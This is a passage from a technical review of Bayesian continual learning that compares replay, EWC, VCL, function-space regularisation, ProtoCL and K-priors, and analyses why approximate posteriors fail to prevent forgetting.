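By Bayes' rule, the posterior after two tasks is proportional to p(D₂|θ)p(D₁|θ)p(θ). Once D₁ is gone, the learner has to approximate some part of this product, and *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2019) classifies methods by which part they approximate. Prior-focused methods such as EWC and VCL replace p(D₁|θ)p(θ) with an approximate posterior. Likelihood-focused methods keep the original prior and estimate p(D₁|θ) by evaluating the current weights on stored examples or on the output of a generative model. On this view, replay also approximates Bayes' rule. VCL with a coreset is a hybrid because it carries the old posterior forward and also trains on stored examples.

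Farquhar and Gal built variational generative replay, a likelihood-focused counterpart to VCL. It trains a generative network on each class of digits and later mixes 6,000 generated images per class into the new training data. On class-incremental Split MNIST it did far better than VCL. They also ran two versions of VCL with 40 stored examples per task, one that carried the posterior forward and one that went back to the original prior before each task. The two performed equally well, so carrying the posterior forward didn't help. But on permuted MNIST, the version that reset its prior did poorly while full VCL did well, so how much the posterior helps depends on the benchmark.

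VCL's uncertainty was also wrong on Split MNIST. A good posterior should leave the network more uncertain about digits it has not yet seen than about digits it has learned. After the first task, VCL's uncertainty no longer distinguished unseen digits from learned ones, but generative replay's did.

### Benchmarks that favour prior-focused methods

In an earlier paper, *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018), Farquhar and Gal argued that the usual benchmarks hide this weakness. They wanted tests to include more than two tasks, use tasks that resemble one another, share one set of outputs across tasks, provide no task labels at test time and forbid unrestricted retraining on old tasks. They found no prior-focused method that had done well on a test meeting all five conditions.

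Permuted MNIST doesn't meet the resemblance condition, because a digit with its pixels scrambled in a new order looks like nothing the network has seen, so its first predictions on the new task are uncertain. In realistic sequences, new inputs are easily confused with old ones, and the network starts by making confident mistakes. These produce large gradients, which probably make old weights harder to protect.

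Separate heads hide a different failure because the network never has to choose between digits from different pairs, such as a 1 and a 7. To show how much this matters, Farquhar and Gal trained single-headed networks and, only at test time, blocked every output except the correct pair. All the methods then succeeded, although VCL and EWC had forgotten every earlier task when all ten outputs were available.

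This also limits what the class-incremental test shows. VCL's network could still distinguish a 0 from a 1 but could not compare digits from different tasks. Replay makes that comparison easy to learn because it puts old and new digits in the same training batches. Part of replay's advantage comes from showing the classes together, and a score near 20% doesn't mean the weights have lost everything about the old digits. It is still a fair test of Bayesian updating, since an exact posterior would also support comparisons across tasks.

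### Penalising changes in the function

Function-space methods also use a posterior from old tasks, but over the network's outputs instead of its weights. *Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Titsias, Schwarz and colleagues, 2019) uses a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The Gaussian process comes from treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain. Each task has its own last layer, with a Gaussian prior over its weights, on top of shared hidden layers that train in the usual way.

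After each task, the learner keeps a few training inputs and a Gaussian q(u) over the function's values u at those inputs. During later tasks it adds one penalty for each earlier task:

KL(q(u) ‖ p_θ(u))

Here p_θ(u) is the distribution over the same values that the current hidden layers produce when the head is drawn from its prior. The penalty grows when the hidden layers change in ways that make the old values implausible.

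To predict on an old task, the learner recomputes the head from the stored values and the current hidden layers. If every hidden unit's output doubled, the head's weights would halve and the predictions would stay the same. A stored posterior over the head's weights would not adjust in this way, so it would go out of date. Titsias and colleagues call this problem representation drift.

They compared their method with ordinary replay of the same number of examples. On permuted MNIST with 200 examples per task, their method reached 94.3% and replay reached 82.3%. On a sequence of handwritten alphabets with two images per character, their method reached 81.5%, replay reached 57.2%, and online EWC, which stores no images, reached 70.0%. The choice of inputs mattered most when there were few of them. With ten per task on permuted MNIST, inputs chosen to represent the rest of the data gave 61.7%,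 and random inputs gave 48.2%. The method needs the task label at test time, so these results provide little evidence about how it would perform on the class-incremental problem.

Pan and colleagues wanted to penalise changes in the predictions directly and to account for uncertainty in all the weights, not just those of the last layer. Their method is functional regularisation of the memorable past (FROMP). With two classes, it works as follows:

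1. After each task, add the new curvature to a running precision for every weight.
2. Keep the inputs with the largest p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. These inputs lie near the decision boundary.
3. Use the gradients of the predictions to convert the weights' variances into a covariance matrix K for the predictions at the stored inputs.
4. On the next task, add ½τ(m − m_old)ᵀK⁻¹(m − m_old) to the loss for each earlier task.

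The vector m holds the current predictions at that task's stored inputs, m_old holds the predictions from just before the new task, and τ is the tunable strength of the penalty. Because of K⁻¹, the penalty is larger for changing a prediction that had low variance under the old posterior, and two nearly identical examples don't count twice.

Pan and colleagues tested FROMP on CIFAR-10 followed by five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100, with a separate output head for each task. With ten stored examples per task, choosing examples near the decision boundary gave about 70% accuracy, compared with 45% for random examples. FROMP and EWC each lost between two and three points on earlier tasks, but FROMP learned new tasks better. Its accuracy on new tasks was 6.1 points higher than that of a network trained on each task alone, while EWC's was only 0.2 points higher. We would expect this if weight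 penalties block many harmless changes.

The uncertainty estimates in K mattered less than the choice of examples. On permuted MNIST, including K raised accuracy from 87.9% to 94.6% when the stored examples were random, but only from 94.6% to 94.9% when they were well chosen. On the CIFAR sequence, including K made no significant difference.

FROMP takes its variances from a Laplace approximation. Rudner, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference*, train them instead. Their method, S-FSVI, gives each weight a mean and a variance, as VCL does, and estimates the mean f and variance k that these imply for each output. In its simplest form, the penalty for one output at one input is

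½[(f − f_old)²/k_old + k/k_old − 1 − log(k/k_old)]

This is VCL's formula for a single weight, with an output replacing the weight. Rudner and colleagues show that FROMP's penalty lacks the terms containing the new variance k. They also show that Titsias and colleagues' method is a version of theirs in which only the network's last layer is uncertain, with an additional penalty on the head's weights.

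| Method | What it keeps from earlier tasks | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Titsias and colleagues | Chosen inputs, and a Gaussian over the function's values there | Hidden layers under which those values are implausible |
| FROMP | Chosen inputs, and the latest weights with their variances | Changes in predictions, scaled by the old uncertainty |
| S-FSVI | Some inputs, and the latest means and variances of the weights | Changes in outputs and in their variances |

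On class-incremental Split MNIST, Rudner and colleagues report accuracies of 92.9% for S-FSVI, 35.3% for FROMP, 32.1% for VCL with a coreset and 17.7% for VCL alone. FROMP also protects outputs, so protecting outputs is not enough by itself.

### Exact updates for class averages

Kessler and colleagues stopped trying to infer a posterior over all the weights after their sampling experiment failed to prevent forgetting in even a tiny network. Their alternative, Prototypical Bayesian Continual Learning (ProtoCL), uses an ordinary network to turn each image into an embedding, which is a list of 128 numbers in the digit experiments. They assume that the embeddings of each class scatter around an average, called the class's prototype, and infer a posterior only for the prototypes and the class frequencies.

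Because the model makes everything Gaussian around the prototypes, the update is the same as in the two-weight example. If the embeddings have variance s² along one coordinate, n new ones add n/s² to the prototype's precision. With s² = 1, a prototype at 2 with precision 4 moves to 2.6 after six new embeddings that average 3, and its precision rises to 10. To classify an image, the model picks the most probable class given the image's embedding. Adding a class only requires adding a prototype, which suits class-incremental learning.

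These updates are exact only if the embedding network stays fixed, but gradient descent changes it at every step, so earlier embeddings go out of date. To keep the old classes apart, the learner mixes stored examples into the training data for each new task. It therefore uses exact inference for only a small part of the model and relies on replay to protect the rest from forgetting.

The table gives Kessler and colleagues' class-incremental results for Split MNIST and for a version with pictures of clothing. Each method that stores examples keeps 200 per task. HIBNN, a Bayesian network with several heads, stores none and uses the uncertainty of its predictions to choose a head.

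| Method | Stored examples | Split MNIST | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | No | 33.0% | 32.8% |
| HIBNN | No | 85.5% | 43.7% |
| VCL with a coreset | Yes | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| FROMP | Yes | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| S-FSVI | Yes | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| ProtoCL | Yes | 93.7% | 82.7% |

How a method uses its stored examples matters, because VCL with a coreset scored about 40 points below ProtoCL with the same number. VCL trains on its coreset only just before making predictions, while the other three use stored examples throughout training. VCL's result also varied widely, with a reported standard error of 18.6 points. HIBNN did well on the digits without stored examples, but not on the clothing.

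Baseline scores can differ widely between papers. FROMP scored 84.4% here and 35.3% in Rudner and colleagues' version of the same test, while S-FSVI scored about 93% in both. The table also has no row for an ordinary network trained with replay on the same 200 examples, so we can't tell how much the Bayesian parts of ProtoCL and S-FSVI add. ProtoCL's clearest advantage over S-FSVI is its shorter training time. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, ProtoCL trained in about six minutes and reached 55.8%, while S-FSVI took over twelve hours and reached 50.9%.

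### The perfect-memory theorem

A theoretical result also appears to favour stored examples. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) set a criterion for each task, such as a loss below some threshold, and count weights as acceptable for that task if they meet it. A learner is optimal if, for any sequence of permitted tasks, its weights after each task are acceptable for every task so far.

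Suppose the weights have only four possible settings, A, B, C and D, and that A and C solve the old tasks. The learner is using A. If B and C solve the next task but A does not, the learner must switch to C, which requires a record that C solves the old tasks and B does not. It therefore has to remember which unused settings still work.

Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. More precisely, they group together settings that no permitted task can distinguish, and the learner must be able to reconstruct at least one member of every group that has passed all the tasks so far. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that for each group there is a permitted task that only its members pass. A more general version allows a series of tasks to single out each group, but adds technical conditions on what the learner stores.

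Perfect memory in this sense doesn't require keeping the raw data. An exact posterior comes close to it because it rates every setting of the weights using all past data, though it records only the total loss, not whether the weights met each task's own threshold. The theorem is therefore much more of a problem for crude summaries of the posterior than for Bayes' rule. For example, a Gaussian with one mean and one variance per weight can't describe an irregular set of acceptable weights.

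The assumptions are also severe, because the learner must succeed on every permitted sequence, including ones designed to expose whatever it has forgotten. If the tasks resemble each other, fewer sequences are possible and less memory may be enough. Storing 200 examples per task also falls short of perfect memory. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that replay does better because stored examples approximate the old data, whereas using a penalty means assuming a particular shape for the acceptable set. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

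The paper's other main claim is that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The paper illustrates this with a linear model that must keep every error below a threshold. This seems a poor example, because a learner that had kept all the data could find such weights efficiently by linear programming.

### When the old data cannot be kept

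Replay requires the learner to keep some data, but many of the reasons for using continual learning rule this out. Farquhar and Gal give the example of a hospital refining a diagnostic system that was first trained on another hospital's records, which aren't allowed to leave that hospital. Keeping even a small sample of old records might break privacy law. Generating examples avoids storing the records, but the generator was trained on them, and Farquhar and Gal recommend tracking formal privacy guarantees from task to task. Titsias and colleagues also accept that other methods may be more suitable when storing data isn't feasible.

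Computation is another drawback. FROMP needs gradients at every stored input in each training step, so the work per step grows with the number of tasks, while online EWC's penalty takes the same amount of work however many tasks came before. Generative replay was accurate in Farquhar and Gal's tests, but they found no settings that made it fast.

### Stored examples as a better posterior

Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, show that storing examples and keeping an old posterior partly overlap. Their K-prior keeps the old weights θ*, a set of old inputs and the old model's predictions at those inputs. In logistic regression, which computes a logit as a weighted sum of an input's features φᵢ, the K-prior can recover the old posterior exactly.

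Let yᵢ be the label of example i, pᵢ(θ) the predicted probability and pᵢ* the old model's prediction. With a Gaussian prior of precision δ, the old objective has the gradient

Σᵢ φᵢ(pᵢ(θ) − yᵢ) + δθ

The K-prior uses the old predictions as labels and centres the Gaussian on θ*, which gives

Σᵢ φᵢ(pᵢ(θ) − pᵢ*) + δ(θ − θ*)

Subtracting the K-prior's gradient from the old objective's gradient leaves Σᵢ φᵢ(pᵢ* − yᵢ) + δθ*. This is the old objective's gradient at θ*, which is zero because training ended at a minimum. The two gradients are therefore equal at every θ, not only near θ*. The K-prior differs from the old objective by at most a constant, so it represents the old posterior exactly without using any old labels.

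If we also approximate pᵢ(θ) − pᵢ* by its slope at θ* times the distance moved from θ*, the K-prior becomes the quadratic penalty of the Laplace approximation, which is the kind EWC uses. In the earlier example of one input with 99 labels of one kind and one of the other, that penalty gave only 0.12 when the average loss rose by 0.86. A K-prior that stores this input once, with the prediction 0.99 and a weight of 100, gives 0.86.

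Keeping every input would save little over full retraining, so the learner stores a subset. The error in the gradient then comes from the missing inputs. Khan and Swaroop store the inputs with the largest p(1 − p), as FROMP does. On small problems, including a network with one hidden layer, K-priors that used 2–5% of the old data mostly matched full retraining. Replaying the same examples with their true labels did worse. One test added every image of the digit 9 to the training data of a logistic regression that separated odd digits from even ones. The K-prior stayed close to full retraining, while a quadratic weight penalty did poorly.

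The exact result does not hold for deep networks because the gradient of each output changes with the weights. This leaves an extra term that depends partly on how badly the old model fitted its training labels. When Khan and Swaroop added the last tenth of CIFAR-10 to a network trained on the rest, K-priors did better than replay but fell short of full retraining even with half the old data stored. They also tested single updates, not long sequences of tasks in which errors could build up.

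K-priors need only the old model's predictions, so the stored inputs don't have to be real examples. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) instead learns a small set of weighted vectors whose combined curvature matches that of the old objective. These vectors could save storage and might remove the need to keep individual records, although a vector that summarises only a few people's data could still reveal something about them.

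## Do failures come from the approximations or from the rule?

Without stored examples, variational continual learning does little better on class-incremental Split MNIST than a network with no protection against forgetting. Exact sequential updating should do much better, because it gives the same posterior as joint training, and an ordinary network trained jointly classifies 98% of the digits correctly. This equivalence helps to locate the fault. If joint training also does badly, the model cannot fit the tasks together, and exact updating would not help. If joint training does well but sequential training does badly, the learner has either stored the old posterior poorly or failed to optimise its objective.

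### What the diagonal approximation loses

Suppose task A's loss is ½ × 10 × (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which depends only on the sum of the two weights, and training stopped at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. Task B's loss is ½ × 10 × (w₁ − 1.5)², which is minimized at w₁ = 1.5 for any w₂. The weights w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = −0.5 minimize both losses. Training on task B with a penalty that uses task A's full curvature matrix leads to these weights, because the penalty stays at zero when one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount.

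The diagonal approximation keeps a precision of 10 for each weight and drops the term that links them. The first weight then stops at 1.0, halfway between its old value and the value that minimizes B's loss. The second stays at 0.5 because neither B's loss nor the penalty moves it.

| What the learner keeps from task A | w₁ | w₂ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full curvature matrix | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
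| Diagonal of the precision matrix | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Each weight's own variance | about 1.5 | 0.5 | about 5 | about 0 |

Tuning the penalty's strength cannot fix this. A stronger penalty keeps w₁ closer to 0.5 and a weaker one lets it move closer to 1.5, but the two losses add up to at least 2.5 as long as w₂ stays where it is. The last row shows the opposite mistake, which is to store only each weight's own variance. Under a weak prior that variance is very large, because each weight could take almost any value if the other compensated, so the learner would protect almost nothing. EWC and VCL both make the mistake in the middle row.

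Ignoring interactions between weights seems to hurt real networks too. The Kronecker-factored penalty, which keeps the interactions within each layer, did much better than the diagonal one on 50 permutations of MNIST. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximate upper bound on how far EWC can let the old task's loss rise. The bound grows with the number of weights because the diagonal discards their interactions. Since this is only a worst-case bound, the measured gap on MNIST is stronger evidence.

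*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022) suggests that ignoring correlations between weights causes less error in deeper networks. Farquhar used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights, trained to separate two crescents of points. At each depth, Farquhar fitted two Gaussians to the main peak of the samples, one with correlations and one without. Dropping the correlations caused a large error in shallow networks and almost none in deeper ones, although the samples for the deepest ReLU networks were less reliable. In published samples from larger text and image networks, most of the layers examined also had weak correlations, but those in the middle of the image networks had stronger ones.

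Farquhar's defence of diagonal posteriors may not help continual learning much. It is mainly about predictions, since a deep network with independent weights can still produce almost any distribution of outputs. Farquhar names continual learning as an exception because the next task uses the posterior over the weights themselves. Weak correlations between weights can also add up, because a correlation matrix for 1,000 weights has 1,000 diagonal entries and 999,000 off-diagonal ones.

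### Equivalent peaks and distant solutions

A Gaussian that kept the correlations would still have only one peak, while a network's posterior has many. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) attributes many of them to permutation and scaling, two ways of changing the weights without changing what the network computes. According to Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, permutation alone produces up to d₁! × d₂! × … equivalent peaks, where d₁, d₂, … are the numbers of units in the hidden layers. For two hidden layers of 400 units each, that maximum is more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰.

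These copies cause no problem for a Gaussian centered on one of them. All the copies also fit later tasks equally well, so if a solution to both tasks lies near another copy, reordering its hidden units gives an equally good solution near the copy the learner kept.

The Gaussian causes problems when it is centred between copies. If two hidden units have incoming weights of 1 and 3, the copy with the units swapped has 3 and 1. Halfway between, both units have a weight of 2 and give the same output, so the network computes a different function. Gelberg and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of two, starting on one of the peaks and using the same kind of KL divergence as VCL. When the peaks were less than about five standard deviations apart, the fit moved to the midpoint and became too wide. They also prove that equivalent peaks lie close together in wide networks with one hidden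 layer. The problem should therefore affect VCL more than EWC, which always centres its Gaussian on weights found by training.

The precisions in a Laplace approximation depend on how the weights are scaled. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, work out how this rescaling affects the approximation, which computes each weight's precision from the curvature of the loss. If one hidden unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, and the only training input is 1, both weights have a curvature of 1. Rescaling the weights to 10 and 0.1 changes their curvatures to 0.01 and 100. A weight's precision therefore can't be interpreted without knowing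 the weight's scale.

This matters less for EWC than it might seem, because the fall in curvature exactly offsets the rise in the weight's scale. A 10% change in the incoming weight adds 0.005 to the quadratic penalty in both versions. The original prior doesn't adjust, since it has the same precision for every weight. A common procedure chooses the precision that best explains the training data. With a noise variance of 1, Pal and Rai's formula gives a precision of 0.41 for the first version of the one-unit network and 0.01 for the second. They fix this by converting every network to a standard scaling before fitting the Gaussian.

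EWC leaves out the original prior, but VCL and natural continual learning start from one. The accuracy of natural continual learning depended heavily on tuning that prior. He and Lin (2020), in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, similarly found that a Bayesian model of digit images did well only when the prior's standard deviation was close to 0.1, even with all the earlier data available.

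Solutions that are not equivalent create a different problem. Suppose task A has the loss 5(w² − 1)², so that −1 and 1 solve it equally well, but only w = 1 solves task B. The exact posterior after A has a peak at each solution, and updating on B's data would select the one at 1. If training on A ended at −1, the Laplace approximation covers only that peak, where the loss has a curvature of 40. If task B's loss has a curvature of 10, the learner ends at −0.6 and solves neither task.

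There is some evidence that networks rarely face this situation on standard benchmarks. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) reports that when joint training started from the weights that had solved the first task, the loss stayed low along the straight path from those weights to the joint solution. This held for both rotated digits and small photographs. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) reports that replay also ends in the same low-loss region as the first task's solution. So a good joint solution exists near the old weights, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues assumed, but the learner fails to reach it. The low loss along the straight path also means that the old task's curvature in that direction is small. A full-matrix penalty should then allow the weights to move that way, while a diagonal penalty may block them, as in the example with the sum of two weights.

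### EWC's perturbation test

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their own approximation after EWC fell short of ten separately trained Atari agents. They trained an agent on one game, added random noise to its weights at every time step, and recorded its score over ten full episodes. They repeated this with noise of different sizes and three different shapes:

- uniform noise, which disturbed all weights equally
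- inverse-Fisher noise, which disturbed a weight more if its Fisher information was low, roughly as EWC would allow
- null-space noise, which disturbed only directions that the Fisher information rated as having no effect at all

Inverse-Fisher noise lowered the agent's score less than uniform noise did, whichever game it had learned. The diagonal Fisher information therefore partly indicates which weights matter. But null-space noise, which should have done no damage, lowered the score as much as inverse-Fisher noise did.

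It is not very surprising that the two kinds of noise did equal harm. Inverse-Fisher noise is largest where the Fisher information is close to zero, so the two are nearly the same if many weights have almost no Fisher information. More importantly, the supposedly irrelevant directions mattered. One possible reason is that a ReLU unit that stays off for every sampled input gives its incoming weights a gradient of zero. Their estimated Fisher information is then zero, which makes them look irrelevant, but a large enough change to them would switch the unit on.

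Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that EWC is too confident that some weights are unimportant. In Bayesian terms, this means EWC overestimates the uncertainty about those weights, because too little importance means too low a precision and therefore too large a variance. Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead describe it as underestimating the uncertainty. Ritter and colleagues also found that their posterior was too wide, especially with the diagonal approximation. They add that some of the excess remained with Kronecker factors, so missing correlations are probably not the whole explanation.

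The test is limited evidence about forgetting, because training on a new game moves the weights in particular directions, which may do more or less damage than random noise. It does show that measuring curvature at a single point can miss a great deal. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call this a significant weakness of their method and suggest using Bayesian neural networks, which represent a range of weights.

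### Why a good summary can be a bad prior

VCL is such a method, and it still forgets. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it would be exact if the true posterior belonged to the chosen family of distributions at every step. Being close to the true posterior is not enough, as He and Lin explain, because VCL's KL divergence compares the approximate and true posteriors mainly where the approximation puts its probability. A region that the approximation leaves out hardly affects the divergence, but the next task may need that region.

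For example, suppose the true posterior gives a region of weights a probability of 1%, and the approximation gives it one in a million. The KL divergence is only about 0.01, so the approximation looks excellent. Suppose the next task's data are then 10,000 times more probable under the weights in that region than elsewhere.

| | True posterior | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Region's probability before the new task | 1% | 0.0001% |
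| Region's probability after the new task | 99% | 1% |

The new data should have moved almost all the probability into the region, but the approximate learner stays outside it. A factor of 10,000 corresponds to a difference of only 9.2 in the total loss, which is less than 0.001 per example over 10,000 training examples.

He and Lin also trained a generative model on MNIST images one digit at a time, using VCL, and compared it with a Bayesian learner that had all the images so far. The Bayesian learner forgot almost nothing, while VCL forgot much more and also did worse than generative replay. VCL's objective differs from the Bayesian learner's only in using an approximation of the old posterior instead of the true one, so He and Lin attribute the whole gap between them to the approximation.

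The error can also grow from task to task, because each update starts from the latest approximation. *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (2024) proposes an objective that uses several earlier posteriors, so an error in any one of them has less effect. This should help with errors that differ from one update to the next, but it can't correct an error that all the posteriors share, such as missing correlations between weights.

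### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo test

Kessler and colleagues tried to remove most of these approximations. They divided points on a plane into five tasks. Every task had the same two classes, circles and squares, and the network received no task label. A two-layer network with ten hidden units could fit all five tasks, since it reached an accuracy of 1.0 when trained on them together.

The procedure for each task was as follows:

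1. Sample the network's posterior with 20 separate Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains, discarding the first 1,000 steps of each and keeping 10,000 more.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the samples, choosing the number of Gaussians by how well the mixture predicts held-out samples.
3. Use the mixture as the prior when sampling the posterior for the next task.

The mixtures had several peaks, unlike VCL's posterior. Kessler and colleagues also tried normalising flows, a more flexible kind of density, but these were unstable and sensitive to the random seed. They checked that the chains had converged and that networks drawn from the mixtures were as accurate on the current task as networks drawn from the original samples.

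The network still forgot the earlier tasks. Over ten random seeds, it did not do noticeably better than single-headed VCL and did clearly worse than multi-headed VCL. A second set of five toy tasks gave similar results.

Kessler and colleagues used the true posterior only for the first task, although they describe the whole experiment as sequential inference with the true posterior. From the second task onwards, the sampler used a fitted mixture as its prior. They attribute the failure to this step, because the mixture removed probability from regions that later tasks needed. The joint training result supports their explanation. Joint training solved every task, with an accuracy of 1.0, and exact updating would have given the same posterior, so the rule cannot have caused the failure.

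He and Lin's argument also explains how the mixture could pass its check and still fail. Networks drawn from the mixture come only from the regions it covers, so their accuracy can't reveal anything about the regions it leaves out. A more flexible density might not solve the problem. A region with a millionth of the old posterior's probability would contribute, on average, 0.2 of the 200,000 samples. If the next task's total loss were 20 lower there than elsewhere, the region should end up with over 99% of the new posterior, but if none of the samples came from it, no density could be fitted to it.

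The experiment therefore shows that replacing VCL's diagonal Gaussian with a richer density fitted to good samples is not enough. It doesn't show that better approximations can't help, because it didn't test a full-covariance Gaussian or a method that keeps some of the old likelihood, as K-priors do. Either might have done better than the mixture, because a Gaussian or a likelihood built from the loss can give sensible values where there are no samples.

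### What separate heads hide

Multi-headed VCL performed best in the toy comparison, but it had the task label at test time and a separate set of output weights (a head) for each task. Single-headed VCL is the fair comparison for the sampled posterior. Kessler and colleagues reasonably conclude that multi-headed VCL retained earlier tasks mostly because of its heads, not its stored posterior.

The same holds on Split MNIST, where Farquhar found that single-headed VCL and EWC both correctly classified only the latest pair of digits. Averaging the curvature over a range of weights therefore gave VCL no advantage over EWC.

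Farquhar also argues that separate heads break the Bayesian derivation, because the recursion would need each task's data to be independent of the other tasks' data given its own head, which is false for related tasks. Treating all the heads as part of one θ restores the recursion, which also answers Kessler and colleagues' similar objection. Farquhar is right that independent heads are a questionable assumption for related tasks, because learning one head should often give information about another.

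De Haan and colleagues go further and argue that weight penalties fail in class-incremental learning no matter how accurate their curvature is. Training on a new example raises the output for its own class and lowers the outputs for the old classes. The lowering varies from one example to the next, but a penalty depends only on the weights, so it can cancel the average interference but not the interference from each example.

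Taken literally, this argument can't be right for every penalty. The exact negative log-posterior also depends only on the weights, and adding it to the new loss gives the objective for joint training. At the best weights, the average gradients of the old and new losses cancel, but the gradients for individual examples need not. Joint training has the same variation between examples and still learns all ten digits. The argument may still apply to a quadratic penalty under ordinary training, where noisy steps can move the weights out of the region where the approximation is accurate.

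Two findings support that narrower reading. Farquhar measured the entropy of a network's first predictions on a second task, where zero means complete certainty. The average was 0.45 on permuted MNIST and 0.003 on Split MNIST, where confident mistakes produce large gradients that outweigh the penalty early in training. Ritter and colleagues describe a related difficulty when a network learns the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. Training on the first five digits pushes the biases for the unseen digits far down, and training on the other five easily overcorrects by doing the same to the biases for the old ones.

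The optimiser may also cause some failures that look like evidence against the approximate posterior, because it determines the path that training takes through the weights. Natural continual learning did far better on class-incremental Split MNIST than an ordinary penalty with the same kind of approximate posterior, even without a tuned prior.

### When no weights fit every task

Exact updating can also give a poor result. Kessler and colleagues show this with a model that assumes all observations scatter around a single number θ. The observations have mean −1 in the first task and 1 in the second. The prior and likelihood are Gaussian, so the update is exact. With a weak prior, the final estimate is the average of all the observations, which fits neither task.

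| Observations in each task | Final estimate | Squared distance from −1 | Squared distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 110 | about 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20, then 200 | about 0.82 | 3.31 | 0.03 |

After the first task the estimate was close to −1, so learning the second task made the model worse at the first. When the tasks have unequal amounts of data, the model's squared error on the task with less data is 100 times that on the other. Kessler and colleagues call this forgetting despite exact inference.

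The word "forgetting" is misleading here, because the model has lost no information it could have used. Joint training on the same observations gives the same estimate, and so does learning the tasks in the opposite order. With a poor approximation, these estimates usually differ. For example, with EWC's separate penalties, the one-weight model described earlier ended at 2.5 or 3.5 depending on the order of the tasks, while joint training gave 3. Training on the tasks in both orders is therefore a quick first check for approximation error, but a conclusive check also requires joint training.

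A more accurate posterior would not improve either row of the table, but a model with two means would fit both tasks. Kessler and colleagues suggest a mixture model for this reason.

The unequal case also shows that Bayes' rule weights tasks differently from most benchmarks. The rule counts every observation equally, so a task with ten times the data gets ten times the influence, whereas benchmarks usually average accuracy over tasks, weighting each task equally. Counting each of the 20 early observations ten times would bring the estimate back to about 0. EWC's λ can give early data the same extra weight, so a value above 1 may sometimes be correcting for task size. On benchmarks with tasks of equal size, a value above 1 must be compensating for something else.

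Kessler and colleagues extend the result to neural networks by treating the loss as quadratic and considering each weight separately. The new mean is again a weighted average of the old mean and the new evidence, so a task with more data has more influence. This should cause harm only when the tasks conflict. In the example where task A fixed the sum of two weights, the full posterior reaches 1.5 and −0.5 whether task B has ten observations or ten thousand, because those weights fit both tasks exactly. Kessler and colleagues also assume that the best weights drift at random between observations. This assumption by itself reduces the influence of old evidence, so imbalance between tasks is not the only source of forgetting in their derivation.

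Misspecification does not explain the standard benchmark failures. Joint training reaches 98% on Split MNIST and solved all of Kessler and colleagues' toy tasks, so weights suited to all the tasks exist in both cases. Misspecification could matter more on an open-ended stream, where nobody can test the model on all the tasks in advance.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A decisive test needs a posterior that the learner can store exactly, which is possible for a very small network. A network with a single input, two hidden units and no biases has four weights. If each weight can take 100 values, there are 100 million possible settings, and a computer can store the probability of each one. To update on a new task, the learner multiplies each probability by the new likelihood and rescales the results. The posterior would still have equivalent peaks, because swapping the two hidden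 units doesn't change the network's output, so the test would keep some of the awkward shape of larger networks' posteriors.

The experiment would use a single head and two sets of tasks, only one of which can be solved by a single setting of the weights. The full table would match joint training on both sets by construction, so its errors would measure the model's own limits. The researchers would then repeat each sequence, replacing the table after every task with a cruder summary: a fitted mixture, a Gaussian with all its correlations, or a diagonal Gaussian. They would compute each new posterior exactly from its summary, so any additional error would come from the summary. Finally, they would use ordinary gradient descent to search for the best weights under each summary, which would measure the error added by the optimiser.

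A larger version could use Kessler and colleagues' ten-unit network. In one run the sampler would keep all the old data, which gives the joint posterior, and in another it would keep only the fitted mixture, as in the original experiment. The runs in between would keep the likelihood of a growing share of the old examples and use a fitted density for the rest. If a Gaussian with correlations came close to joint training, better curvature estimates would be worth computing. If accuracy recovered only as the old examples returned, the case for compressing past data into a distribution over weights would be much weaker, even though the failure would not come from Bayes' rule.

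## Should a learner keep everything or forget on purpose?

Exact sequential updating only ever adds precision, so the learning rates shrink towards zero on an endless stream of tasks. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault.

### How new learning fades under EWC

Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, calculate the slowdown for EWC by extending a derivation from Kirkpatrick's team. In their toy problem, each task is to memorise one random pattern and its random label. The network has M hidden units with fixed random incoming weights, so training changes only the output weights W. The hidden activations for the new pattern form a vector x, scaled to length 1, and y is the label. Each task adds an average Fisher information of 1/M to every output weight, so on task t EWC minimises

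½(Wx − y)² + ½(t/M)‖W − W_old‖²

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for W gives

W = W_old + (y − W_old x)xᵀ/(1 + t/M)

The network's answer for the new pattern therefore moves a fraction 1/(1 + t/M) of the way from its old value to the correct label. With 100 hidden units, that fraction is a half on task 100 and a tenth on task 900. Once t is much larger than M, the fraction is roughly proportional to 1/t.

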